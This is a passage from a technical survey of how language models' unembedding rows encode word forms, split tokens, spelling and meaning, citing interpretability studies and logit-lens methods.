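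The word part may have several components. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend their approach to features without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The row for " cats" could combine components for "animal", "cat" and "plural".

### Irregular forms

The training update for an unembedding row depends on contexts, not spelling. " Went" follows much the same contexts as other past-tense verbs, so the offset from " go" to " went" should resemble the one from " walk" to " walked". Differences in frequency could still make the offsets differ, since many irregular verbs are among the most common words in English.

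Neither Reif and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report separate results for irregular forms. Park and colleagues include the pair "bad" and "worse" among their comparatives, which as a group passed the test against random pairs.

Reif and colleagues' past participles come closer to a separate test of irregular forms, though only for input embeddings. The 14 words in this group are presumably irregular forms such as "taken", because the participle and past tense of a regular verb such as "walk" are the same token. Llama 3 named 64% of the participles directly, compared with 71% for the past tense as a whole. Qwen2.5 named 79% and OLMo 2 named all 14. Irregular forms show no sign of doing worse here, but many such participles share the ending "-en", and 14 words are too few for a firm conclusion.

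Verbs such as "put" don't fit the scheme, because their base form and past tense are the same token. That token's row has to score highly both in contexts that call for the base form and in those that call for the past tense, so it cannot consist of a word part and a single form part.

### Ambiguous endings

"Walks" can be a plural noun or a verb. Reif and colleagues gave such ambiguous words a separate offset from those for clear plurals and clear verbs. The ambiguous group is the largest of the three, with about 1,600 of the roughly 2,500 tokens. Its direct accuracy was 87%, compared with 92% for clear plurals and 90% for clear verbs, so ambiguity lowers accuracy only slightly when the ambiguous words have their own offset. The test measures only whether the model writes "walks", not whether it understands the word as a noun or a verb.

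The unembedding row for " walks" has to score highly both after "two long", where it is a plural noun, and after "she often", where it is a verb. The part of the row that encodes its form must therefore combine the effects of the plural and the verb ending. The mix probably depends on how often the word occurs in each role, which differs between "walks" and, say, "thinks". This is another reason to expect remainders that vary from word to word.

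German adjectives may have a more extreme form of this problem. The same ending can mark several combinations of case, gender and number, but Reif and colleagues treated each combination of UniMorph's grammatical labels as a separate change. In EuroLLM 9B, composed input vectors were right 21% of the time for German adjectives, compared with 82% for German verbs and 95% for capitalization.

### Rare derivations

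Derivations form new words, such as "walker" or "walkable" from "walk". Few have their own token, so their offsets are computed from very few words. In Llama 3, the offset for "-ic" came from two words and those for "un-" and "re-" from three each. The 100% accuracy for "-ic" means little, because Reif and colleagues describe no held-out words. Without them, each of the two words would have supplied half of the offset used to test it. Even with this advantage, only 31% of all derivations with their own token passed. When a derivation failed, the model often interpreted the composed vector as the base word.

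The problem probably comes from suffixes having more than one meaning, as well as from small samples. A plural changes the meaning of most nouns in the same way, but "-er" can turn a verb into a person, as in "teacher", or a device, as in "printer". These words appear in different contexts, so they are less likely to share an offset.

Park and colleagues found shared directions for derivations in unembedding space, including "-able" (six pairs) and "un-" (five pairs). This is compatible with the failures in the naming test, because their test checks only whether the differences have something in common, whereas the composed vector in the naming test must identify the exact word. They also used Llama 2, which has a small vocabulary, and such models had the most regular offsets in Reif and colleagues' comparison.

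## Words split into several tokens

A word that the tokenizer splits has no unembedding row of its own. Just before " walkable", for example, GPT-4 can score only the word's first piece, " walk". It uses the same row for the complete word " walk" and for every other word that begins with this piece.

### One row for many words

If the model splits each word in only one way, the probability of a first piece a is the sum of the probabilities of all words w that begin with it:

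p(a) = Σ_w P(w)

The sum includes the piece itself if it is also a complete word. A high score for the piece can come from any of these words.

Llama 2's tokenizer splits " patrolling" into " pat" and "rolling", according to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024). Suppose " patting" and a few other words also begin with the token " pat". The table gives invented probabilities for two contexts.

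| Next word | After "She was gently" | After "The guards were" |
|---|---|---|
| patting | 30% | 0.4% |
| patrolling | 0.2% | 8% |
| other words that begin with the piece " pat" | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Total for the first piece " pat" | 31% | 9% |

The word " patrolling" is split into " pat" and "rolling". After "She was gently", " pat" is more than three times as likely as after "The guards were", but the whole word is 40 times less likely. Using the score of " pat" as the score of " patrolling" would therefore rank the two contexts in the wrong order. The score of " patrolling" differs from that of other words starting with " pat" only at the next step, where "rolling" has a probability of 0.6% in the first context and 89% in the second.

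The mixture also shapes the row. In the averaged training formula, the term that moves a row towards its contexts is the token's frequency times the mean hidden state before it. For a first piece, this term is a sum over its words:

f_a m_a = Σ_w f_w m_w

If the two contexts in the table were equally common and there were no others, " patting" would account for 76% of the occurrences of " pat" and " patrolling" for about 20%. Early in training, the row would move mostly towards the hidden states that precede " patting".

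Later, the row has to fit both contexts. Imagine a second model with the same hidden states but a separate row v_w for each of these words. The two models give the same predictions if, for every hidden state h,

u_a · h = log Σ_w exp(v_w · h)

The left side is linear in h and the right side generally is not, so a single row can usually satisfy the equation only approximately. Near a given hidden state, the right side changes with h as the dot product of h with a fixed weighted average of the rows v_w would, where each weight is that word's share of the first piece's probability. After "The guards were", 89% of the weight is on " patrolling", and after "She was gently", 97% is on " patting". The row of " pat" therefore has to act like a different word's row in each context.

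The one exception would be if the words that share a first piece occurred in the same proportions in every context. Their logits would then need to differ only by a constant, so one row could represent them all.

Even then, the first piece would have a higher average probability than any one of the words it begins. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) derives and confirms in experiments that unembedding rows encode a token's average probability along a common direction. The row of a piece that begins many words should therefore lie further along this direction than the row of any one of those words would.

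### Three kinds of first piece

Whether the first piece's row should lie near the row that the whole word would have depends on the contexts the two share.

When " walkable" is split, its first token, " walk", is a related word. Both words appear in text about streets and distances, but " walk" is usually a noun or verb, while " walkable" is an adjective that often follows words such as "very". The word " walk" is far more common, so it supplies most of the token's contexts. We expect the token's row to lie closer to those of " walks" and " walked" than to a row for " walkable". The first token of a split plural or past tense should match the full word better, because these forms keep more of the base form's contexts.

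The results are also mixed in Lei and colleagues' clusters of Mistral 7B's unembedding rows, where "comfortable" is in the same cluster as "comfort" but "faster" is in a different cluster from "fast". These words all have their own tokens, so they are only indirect evidence of how split words would behave.

When a tokenizer splits " patrolling" into " pat" and "rolling", the first token is also an unrelated word. The row for " pat" reflects the noun and verb "pat" and every other word that starts with that token, and little of that text is about guards. The rows for " pat" and " patrol" should therefore be no closer than those of unrelated words, unless " patrolling" accounts for a large share of the occurrences of " pat".

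The first token of a split word sometimes has no meaning on its own. Llama 2's tokenizer splits " northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and " n" begins many unrelated words. The unembedding row for " n" averages over the contexts of all these words, so it should not lie near any one of them.

But a meaningless piece can also be an almost perfect substitute for a word. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "Hawaii", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into " Hawai" and "i" when it is capitalized. Hardly any words except "Hawaii" and "Hawaiian" begin with " Hawai", so the row for " Hawai" should be close to the one "Hawaii" would have as a single token. In lowercase, the word becomes " ha", "w", "ai" and "i", and the first piece begins many other words. Similarly, among Mistral's rows, "educ" is in the same cluster as "education" and "educational".

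The share of a first piece's occurrences that belong to the word is therefore a better guide to interpreting the piece's logit than the piece's meaning. Researchers can first estimate this share from a large sample of text.

### Substitutes built from the pieces' rows

A word split into several tokens has no unembedding row of its own, so its distance to other rows can't be measured. But developers who add tokens to a trained model have to create rows for them, and their results give some idea of how well the rows of the pieces can substitute for a row for the whole word.

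The simplest substitute is a copy of the first piece's row, which gives the new token the same logit as the first piece in every context. In the example, a new token for " patrolling" would start with a probability of about 24% after "She was gently" (31% divided by the new total of 131%), although the word's true probability is 0.2%.

Another option is to average the pieces' rows. The logit of an average row is the average of the pieces' logits, so the new token's probability is roughly the geometric mean of theirs. If " pat" has a probability of 9% after "The guards were" and "rolling" has 0.01%, the new token " patrolling" gets about 0.3%, far below the correct 8%. The row of "rolling" gives a low logit here because training adapted it to positions in the middle of a word or after punctuation.

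In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) compared such substitutes when they added 25,600 Hindi tokens to Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. The model is untied, so they could vary the new unembedding rows while keeping the same rule for the new input embeddings. The table shows the loss on Hindi text before any further training and after 50 training steps (about 420 million tokens).

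| New unembedding row | Loss at the start | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the longest piece's row | 8.16 | 3.12 |
| Average of the pieces' rows | 7.37 | 2.75 |
| Average weighted by the pieces' lengths | 7.26 | 2.72 |

The longest piece alone was clearly the worst substitute, but the longest piece need not be the first, so this result does not directly test first pieces. The small advantage of weighting by length is less certain, and Joshi and colleagues found that differences between the best methods shrank with more training.

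Row length mattered much more. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. When Joshi and colleagues stretched the averaged unembedding rows to the typical length of existing Hindi rows, the initial loss rose from 7.37 to 17.62. They attribute this to inflated logits. The rows for the pieces probably share a component that survives averaging, and stretching makes this component larger than in an ordinary row.

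In *AdaptiVocab*, Nakash, Calderon and colleagues (2025) weight the first piece most heavily in a new token's unembedding row and the last piece most heavily in its input embedding. They reason that the model has to choose the new token where it would have chosen the first piece, then continue as it would have after the last piece. This partly agrees with the mixture argument, since the first piece's row is the only one that training adapted to the contexts before the word. But training also adapted that row to the contexts before all other words that begin with the same piece.

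These rows are starting points for training. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses plain averages in a tied model and explicitly does not claim that the average is the model's own representation of the word.

### How a model assembles a split word

When a model reads a split word, its early layers combine the pieces into one vector at the position of the last piece, which researchers call detokenization. This vector is an intermediate hidden state that exists only after the model has read the whole word, so it cannot help the model score the first piece.

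Feucht and colleagues found an early sign of this process in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. After the early layers, the probes could still recover the current and previous tokens at most positions, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the last piece of a word or name. For example, " northeastern" is split into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and the hidden state at "astern" seems to lose the information about these pieces. Some of that information may remain, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

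The effect is clear on average but unreliable for detecting individual words. When Feucht and colleagues used it to extract units from 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences they found for Llama 2 were split words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama 3.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Tokens to Words* that the assembled vector can identify the whole word. They split single-token words into arbitrary pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with all input embeddings. In Llama 2 7B, the closest embedding around layer 15 of 32 was the original word's in more than 80% of cases.

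Words without their own token have no embedding to compare the hidden state with, so Kaplan and colleagues put the hidden state into a repetition prompt, as Reif and colleagues later did with their composed vectors. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word 64% of the time. For 23% of the words, it failed with the hidden state from every layer.

One study describes two stages in how a model combines the tokens of a split word. Attention first brings information from the earlier tokens to the last one, and the feedforward layers then add the vector of the whole word. The researchers tested this on words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", by removing the roughly 5% of feedforward updates that matched the whole word. The share of words they could identify fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

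Later work supports the two stages but casts doubt on whether the second is a lookup. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found both stages in twelve models from eight families. In Llama 2 7B, most of this processing happens in the second layer. When they gradually scaled that layer's feedforward output up from zero, the match with the whole word's vector improved smoothly, with no threshold at which a stored word appeared. The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues is limited, because they had already described a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors.

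Busigin and Pinter also show that a meaningful first piece does not necessarily help. When "advanced" was split into " ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 made nearly the same predictions as after the intact word. When it was split into " advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word. They tested only words that also have their own token, so the mechanism could differ for words that the tokenizer normally splits.

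Models also combine tokens into parts of words. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". They could read "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" after the first layer, and "Layla" from the hidden state at "la" after the fifth.

### Making a row from the assembled vector

Kaplan and colleagues used the assembled vector to create an unembedding row for a split word. That vector is a hidden state formed when the model reads the word, but the model uses the row to predict the word, so they needed a map from the hidden-state space to the unembedding space.

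1. They ran the split word through the model and took the hidden state r at its last piece, from the earliest layer at which the repetition prompt produced the word.
2. They ran every existing token t through the model on its own and recorded its hidden state h_t at the same layer.
3. They scaled all hidden states and unembedding rows to the same length and looked for the matrix T that best turns one into the other:

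   minimise Σ_t |T h_t − u_t|², subject to TᵀT = I

4. They applied T to r and scaled the result to the typical length of an unembedding row.

Because TᵀT = I, T is orthogonal and can only rotate and reflect vectors, so it preserves the cosines between hidden states from the same layer. Clusters among the new rows therefore show how the model represents the words in its input. Ordinary training might have placed the rows differently.

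Kaplan and colleagues made new input embeddings the same way, using a separate map. They then trained one correction matrix for the new input embeddings and another for the new rows on 20 million tokens, keeping the original weights frozen. The method's results therefore also depend on this training.

The table shows how often Llama 2 7B, which is untied, predicted the correct next token. The comparison method averages the pieces' vectors instead of using the mapped hidden states.

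| Text and measure | Original model | Averages | Mapped hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia: new token | – | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| English Wikipedia: new token or first piece | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| English Wikipedia: all words | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Medical abstracts: new token | – | 12.3% | 18.0% |
| Medical abstracts: new token or first piece | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Medical abstracts: all words | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
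| Arabic Wikipedia: new token | – | 11.7% | 40.2% |
| Arabic Wikipedia: new token or first piece | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |
| Arabic Wikipedia: all words | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Mapped hidden states did better than averages on every measure and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On English Wikipedia, the expanded model predicted the new token in 17.1% of cases and the old first piece in another 11.3%. The original model scored 32.2%, but that figure is not quite comparable because it includes every correct first piece, even if the model would have continued with a different word.

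The Arabic result looks strongest but covers the fewest words. Kaplan and colleagues added only words they could recover with the repetition prompt, about 10,100 of 14,100 in English Wikipedia but only 700 of 4,400 in Arabic. The accuracies also depend on the new input embeddings, so they do not measure the quality of the new unembedding rows alone.

Mehta and colleagues tested the method in 14 languages with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. It beat the alternatives for most languages in non-Latin scripts, by about 20 points in several, but plain averages did best for languages in the Latin script. This seems to conflict with the English results above. It may be because Mehta and colleagues trained the new vectors after creating them, which can make up for a poor starting point. Their main benchmarks test topic classification and reading comprehension, and a model can do well on both without writing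 the new words, so the scores are weak evidence about unembedding rows.

Some newer methods do not create separate unembedding rows. *Token Distillation* (2025) trains a new input embedding until the text after it produces nearly the same hidden states as it did with the original pieces. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* predicts input embeddings from hidden states in Llama 3.2 1B. That model uses the same matrix for input embeddings and unembeddings, so each predicted vector would also have to serve as the unembedding row.

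## Shared meaning, shared spelling or shared contexts

The words " walk" and " walked" mean nearly the same thing, share four letters and appear in similar text. Any of these similarities could explain why their unembedding rows are close, so we can't tell from such pairs which one matters. Pairs that are alike in only one respect are more informative.

### What each explanation predicts

During training, a model receives token numbers, not letters. If someone swapped the strings " walk" and " zebra" in the vocabulary after the tokenizer had processed the training text, the token numbers and every trained row would stay the same. Letters therefore cannot affect a row directly. Dictionary meanings cannot either, because the gradient of a row contains only hidden states and probabilities.

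A token's unembedding row depends on the text that comes before the token, the token's frequency and the row's random starting value. Meaning and spelling can affect the rows only by making the contexts of two tokens similar. Words with the same meaning often fit the same contexts. Words with similar spelling may share contexts because they are forms of one word, or because the tokenizer splits them in similar ways.

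The table shows what we should expect for unembedding rows if only one kind of similarity mattered.

| Pair | Shared meaning | Shared spelling | Shared contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk, walked | close | close | fairly close: same topics, different grammar |
| nation, notion | far apart | close | far apart, although both are nouns |
| go, went | close | far apart | fairly close, like "walk" and "walked" |
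| big, large | close | far apart | close |
| nation, quickly | far apart | far apart | far apart |

Shared spelling is the easiest explanation to test, because it alone predicts that "nation" is closer to "notion" than "big" is to "large". Shared meaning and shared contexts mostly predict the same results. For input embeddings, the relevant context is mainly the text after the token.

### A space built from letters alone

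*Kronecker Embeddings* shows what a space organised by spelling would look like. It replaces learned input embeddings with a fixed encoder that has one dimension for each combination of a byte and a position, such as "n in first place". If two tokens have L and L′ bytes and the same byte in s positions, the cosine of their codes is

cos = s / √(L L′)

"Nation" and "notion" in lowercase match in five of six positions, which gives 5/6, or 0.83. The table applies the formula to other pairs.

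| Pair | What the words share | Cosine of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| compute, commute | spelling | 0.86 |
| nation, notion | spelling | 0.83 |
| walk, walked | spelling and meaning | 0.82 |
| go, went | meaning | 0 |
| big, large | meaning | 0 |
| run, RUN | same word | 0 |
| run, ␣run | same word | 0 |

The last two values are zero because capital letters have different bytes and a leading space moves every letter by one position.

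Learned vectors are arranged very differently. In the public models that Shravan examined, the nearest neighbours of "run" were mostly its own variants, and "run" and "RUN" had a cosine similarity of about 0.5. With DeepSeek's vocabulary, the encoder's five nearest neighbours of "run" were "rund", "ru", "runner", "ron" and "runs", none of which was among the five nearest in DeepSeek's own input embeddings.

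A spelling measure that ignored capitals and spaces would place "run" next to "RUN", but it would also place "nation" next to "notion". Shravan gives no learned cosine for "nation" and "notion" or for "compute" and "commute", so the neighbour lists are the best available evidence.

In the small tied model that Shravan trained, the ten nearest neighbours of "nation" included words with related meanings, such as "world" and "population". In the matching model with the byte encoder, they included the similarly spelled words "cation", "ration" and "potion". The absence of "notion" from the first list proves little, because it was absent from the second list too.

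The learned list contained the fragments "ation" and "itution", which look like a spelling effect, but shared contexts could also explain them. Without a leading space, "nation" can end a longer word such as "hallucination", where it follows the beginning of the word, as "ation" and "itution" do.

An example from Yao and Xu separates the effect of spelling from that of context more directly. In a set of mathematical texts, the tokens "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" often served as denominators, and the next token was usually "\*" or a closing bracket. Their input embeddings were very similar. The token "/e" follows the same spelling pattern but never occurred in the texts, and its embedding did not resemble the others.

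Shared spelling isn't necessary for closeness either. The artificial twins that Schäfer and colleagues created were separate token numbers, with no letters for the model to compare. Their vectors, probably input embeddings, still had an average cosine of about 0.8. Vectors from word2vec, an older and simpler method, aligned even more strongly on the same data. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the twins received similar gradients because they had the same distribution of contexts. The twins also had the same meaning, so this experiment can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of contexts.

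### Words that share only their meaning

In the input embeddings that Guha examined, "cat" and "dog" showed only limited direct similarity, unlike "cat" and its variants. He suggests that related words each lean independently towards a shared direction, such as one for "animal", rather than towards each other. He calls this account speculative.

Such a direction would produce low cosines. If two vectors each have a cosine of c with a shared direction and have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is c². With c = 0.4, it is 0.16. For their cosine with each other to reach 0.5, the shared direction would have to account for half of each vector's squared length.

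This arithmetic doesn't show whether the shared direction comes from meaning or from contexts. "Cat" and "dog" could share an "animal" direction because both words name animals, or because both follow phrases such as "she fed the". They are also a weak test of the meaning explanation, because they are related words rather than synonyms.

Lei and colleagues' hand-picked clusters of Mistral 7B's unembedding rows include better examples, such as a cluster containing the synonyms "guy" and "dude". Among the examples discussed earlier, only "weather" and "rather" have similar spellings but unrelated meanings.

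Shared meaning or shared contexts could explain why variants are usually closer than synonyms. Most common words have several meanings, and variants tend to share all of them. "Run" and "run" can both refer to jogging, operating a program or standing for election, while "jog" shares only the first meaning. The capitalised and lowercase forms of a word therefore have more contexts in common than most synonyms do. Similar spelling is a good sign that two tokens belong to the same word, so it could correlate with closeness even if the letters themselves have no effect.

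Pairs such as "go" and "went" would be a useful check, because they are forms of one word but share no letters. The few past participles in Reif and colleagues' tests provide little evidence about such pairs, because irregular participles such as "taken" share most of their letters with the base form.

### Letters that a classifier can read from the vectors

Several studies show that token vectors contain information about spelling. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained a small neural network for each letter to predict from a token's input embedding whether the token contains that letter. They put all forms of a word together in either the training data or the test data, so that no network was tested on "walks" after training on "walk".

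They report an F1 score of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and separate embedding and unembedding matrices, compared with 48 for random vectors. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases found. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) states that the 93.7 applies only to the letter z.

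When Sato and Sasano repeated the test for all letters and matched the lengths of tokens with and without each letter, accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so its result also shows that stored unembedding rows contain some information about letters.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, MW and JB reported that linear probes did almost as well as neural networks on GPT-J's input embeddings. A linear probe uses a single direction to separate tokens with a property from tokens without it. To predict a token's first letter, they trained 26 probes and chose the one whose direction had the highest cosine similarity with the token's embedding. This was correct for about 98.7% of 46,893 tokens.

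*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) found much less information about later letters in input embeddings. Its neural networks identified the first letter in more than 80% of cases for Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, but accuracy fell with each later letter. Linear probes failed to extract the letters. When prompted, Llama 3 8B still spelled 94% of the tokens correctly, because its later layers recovered information that was hard to read from the embedding.

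The conflict over linear probes may come partly from the choice of tokens. Hiraoka and Inui used only lowercase tokens with a leading space and at least five letters, and they tested their probes on tokens left out of training. The GPT-J set included capitalised forms and forms without a space, and MW and JB calculated F1 scores over the whole set. MW and JB's probes may have scored higher because the same tokens, or other forms of the same words, were in the training data.

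### Why readable letters do not explain closeness

A probe can detect a property that barely affects the distance between vectors. MW and JB found that the cosines between tokens and letter directions were generally very small. If a token's embedding has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction for its first letter, that direction accounts for 1% of the vector's squared length. By the same arithmetic as for "animal", sharing this letter adds only about 0.01 to the cosine between two such tokens. A probe can still detect this small component if tokens without the letter have consistently lower values along that direction. Variants of a word typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.5, so a single letter direction explains almost none of their closeness.

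The contributions of a word's many letters could add up, but its letters also correlate with its grammar. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12% of American English words contain a "y", compared with 85% of adverbs, so a probe can find many tokens with a "y" by finding the adverbs.

To measure this effect, they replaced GPT-J's embeddings with estimates of each token's part of speech and whether it was a name. Letter probes trained on these estimates had an F1 score of 61, compared with 50 for the control. Grammar therefore explains some, but far from all, of the spelling that probes can recover from the embeddings.

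Shared spelling may cause the clustering, but the clustering may also be why a probe can detect spelling. If shared contexts bring " walk" and " Walk" together, a probe that learns that " walk" starts with "w" will usually classify " Walk" correctly too, because the two are close. Kaushal and Mahowald prevented this by keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the data split.

A direction in the embedding can reveal a property of a token even when the model's behaviour depends little on that direction. For more than 1,000 tokens, MW and JB removed the part of the embedding that lay along the direction for the token's first letter. GPT-J still named the correct first letter for about 94.5% of the tokens, only slightly below the 96.7% for unchanged embeddings. In half of the failures, it named the second letter instead, so the directions probably have some connection to how the model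 spells. But most of the information the model used must lie elsewhere in the embedding.

### Giving every word a random spelling

Sato and Sasano ran the most direct test of how spelling gets into the vectors. They trained nanoGPT, a small model with GPT-2's architecture, on about 13 billion tokens of web text. In one altered version of the text, they replaced each vocabulary item with the same random string everywhere, so "she" might always become "wij". This preserved grammar and word order, but the letters no longer had any connection to meaning. In another version, they replaced each letter at random each time it appeared, which destroyed the words.

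The table shows how often probes correctly decided whether a token contained a given letter.

| Training text | Usual word pieces as tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random spelling for each word | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| New random letters each time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

With whole words as tokens, giving each word a fixed random spelling reduced accuracy to chance. The model still received essentially the same sequence of words, so words with similar contexts should still have had similar vectors. For example, "walk" and "walked" would be just as close if they were spelled "gkas" and "qwmm". Sato and Sasano did not measure distances between vectors, but this follows from the way training works.

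NanoGPT normally uses one matrix for both input embeddings and unembedding rows. Unless Sato and Sasano changed this setting, their results also apply to the stored unembedding rows, which makes their work the closest thing to a controlled study of spelling in those rows.

They also measured how much word endings contribute. Removing inflections from the training text, so that "walked" became "walk", lowered accuracy for whole words from 61.2% to 58.2%. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when suffixes such as "-ly" were removed too. Endings therefore account for about a third of the margin over chance.

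Spelling matters more when the tokenizer splits words, because the letters then affect which tokens appear together. Sato and Sasano tested this with a tokenizer that cut every word into pieces of three letters. Letter probes performed at chance (50.1% accuracy) on pieces at the start of a word but reached 80.3% on later pieces. English spelling restricts which letters can follow others, so "tch" is likely after a short vowel and unlikely after most consonants.

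When a token is a later piece of a word, the letters before it are part of its context. Two such tokens can therefore have close unembedding rows because they fit after the same letters, even if they share no meaning. A whole word with a leading space usually follows another word, whose letters are little help in predicting the next token. An exception is " an", which is usually followed by a word that begins with a vowel sound.

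The order in which a tokenizer merges letters has a similar effect. When Sato and Sasano used randomly chosen letters and a tokenizer whose merges they specified, probes reached 62.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50.1% when they randomly replaced the resulting tokens with others of the same length. Some information about letters therefore comes from the tokenizer, even when the text contains no meaningful words.

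A long word such as "dictionary" is split into tokens in many different ways across its inflected forms and misspellings. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that a model may also learn which letters each token contains because this could help it connect these different splits. When they split 5% of words in unusual ways before training simple word vectors, the F1 score of letter probes rose from 63.2 to 66.0. When they split half of the words this way, the score fell to 62.3, probably because each token then occurred less often.

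Models do not seem to learn everything useful about spelling by these routes. Rabe and colleagues added vectors for the first 16 bytes of each token to the token embedding, and performance improved on both spelling tasks and standard benchmarks. This should have helped much less if ordinary embeddings contained complete spellings in a convenient form.

### Separate spaces for meaning and form

If a word's vector encodes both meaning and form, its cosine similarity to another vector reflects both without distinguishing them. Feucht and colleagues separated the two in the hidden states of Llama 2 7B, using the meaning-copying and form-copying attention heads described earlier.

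They gave the model each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and took the hidden state at the word's last token. An attention head multiplies hidden states by its own weights to extract what it copies. They added up these weights for the 80 heads that copied meaning most strongly to get one matrix that extracts meaning, and built another for form the same way. They tested analogies by checking whether the correct word was the nearest neighbour to the result of the vector arithmetic.

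| Analogy | Unchanged hidden states | Meaning heads | Form heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens − Greece + China = Beijing | 47% | 80% | less accurate than meaning heads |
| coding − code + dance = dancing | about 30% | less accurate than form heads | about 80% |

The figures in the second row come from Feucht and colleagues' project page. These tests looked for the nearest neighbour only among the words in the task, which is easier than searching the whole vocabulary. Accuracy stayed about the same when the matrices kept only the strongest 256 of their 4,096 directions, so each kind of information occupies a fairly small part of the space.

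Plurals are a clear example of the difference between meaning and form. Analogies between singular and plural nouns worked with both matrices, while those between verbs with and without "-s" worked only with the form matrix. Feucht and colleagues suggest this is because the verb ending mostly marks agreement with the subject. "Walks" describes the same action as "walk", whereas "dogs" means more than one dog.

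These results concern hidden states after the model has read a word. The model compares an unembedding row with the final hidden state before the word appears, so the percentages do not apply to unembedding rows. The matrices cannot simply be applied to the rows either, because they extract information from hidden states of particular layers, and the unembedding rows may represent it in other directions.

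There is still reason to look for more than one kind of closeness between unembedding rows. Two rows could be almost identical in the directions that distinguish words but clearly different in those that distinguish a word's forms. Park and colleagues found a capitalisation direction in Llama 2's unembedding rows, which supports this possibility but does not show that the remaining directions represent meaning.

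### Whether meaning differs from use

Shared meaning and shared contexts may be the same explanation for the clustering. On a view associated with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use in the language. If so, two words with the same contexts have the same meaning.

Words with the same meaning can fit different positions in a sentence. English speakers say "She is likely to win" but not "She is probable to win", although "it is likely" and "it is probable" mean much the same. A child can be "asleep" or "sleeping", but only "sleeping" fits before the noun in "the sleeping child". " Now" and " now" differ even less in meaning, yet the preceding text often determines which one is correct. The difference between two tokens' unembedding rows has to encode their log-odds in every context, so the rows of such pairs must differ even if the words mean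 the same thing.

"Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they fit many of the same contexts, such as after "The water was too". We would therefore expect their rows to be fairly close.

A defender of the objection can reply that "likely" and "probable" differ in use and therefore, strictly, in meaning. This reply is consistent, but by the same reasoning " Now" and " now" also differ in meaning. The claim that variants have close rows because they mean the same thing then means only that their contexts are similar.

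Even if a word's meaning is its use, its unembedding row reflects only part of that use. The text that follows a word is also part of its use, but it mainly shapes the word's input embedding. In the untied version of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other and found an average cosine of 0.574 between a token's two vectors. The unembedding rows matched a tied model's matrix more closely. An untied model's input and unembedding matrices therefore capture related but different information about how words are used.

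The choice of context also affects simpler word vectors. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) compares vectors based on different grammatical relations between words. Some broad similarities held across relations, but a word's nearest neighbours overlapped relatively little, so two words can be close under one relation and not under another.

None of the studies discussed here directly compares meaning, spelling and contexts in an untied unembedding matrix. Researchers could take pairs of words that match in frequency and part of speech, then measure how close their rows are, how much their letters overlap and how similar the average hidden states before the two words are. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) uses human ratings of word similarity to study token embeddings, and such ratings could serve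 as a measure of meaning independent of the model. If contexts are the immediate cause of closeness, letter overlap and human ratings should add little to a prediction based on hidden-state similarity.

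## What one token's logit says about a word or concept

Researchers often interpret a vector inside a model by computing its dot product with every unembedding row and listing the tokens with the highest scores. A high score for " Dog" may lead them to conclude that the vector relates to dogs, but the score can also come from capitalisation, because the row for " Dog" has something in common with the rows for other capitalised words as well as with those for other forms of "dog".

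### Reading hidden states and components

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which becomes the final hidden state. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the total after an earlier layer. The resulting scores show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that these scores show what information is present, not what the model uses or will write, because later layers can overwrite the top token.

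Readings from early layers are the least reliable because training does not directly fit those layers' outputs to the unembedding rows. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, therefore uses only the last ten layers and does not treat the readings as direct causal evidence. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) instead uses a tuned lens, which passes each hidden state through a trained map before unembedding it, so that the resulting predictions better match the model's final ones.

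The same arithmetic works for a single component, such as one attention head. If researchers keep the scale of the last normalisation fixed, each component adds its own vector d to the final hidden state. Its direct contribution to the logit of a token whose unembedding row is u is u · d. This leaves out any effect the component has through later layers.

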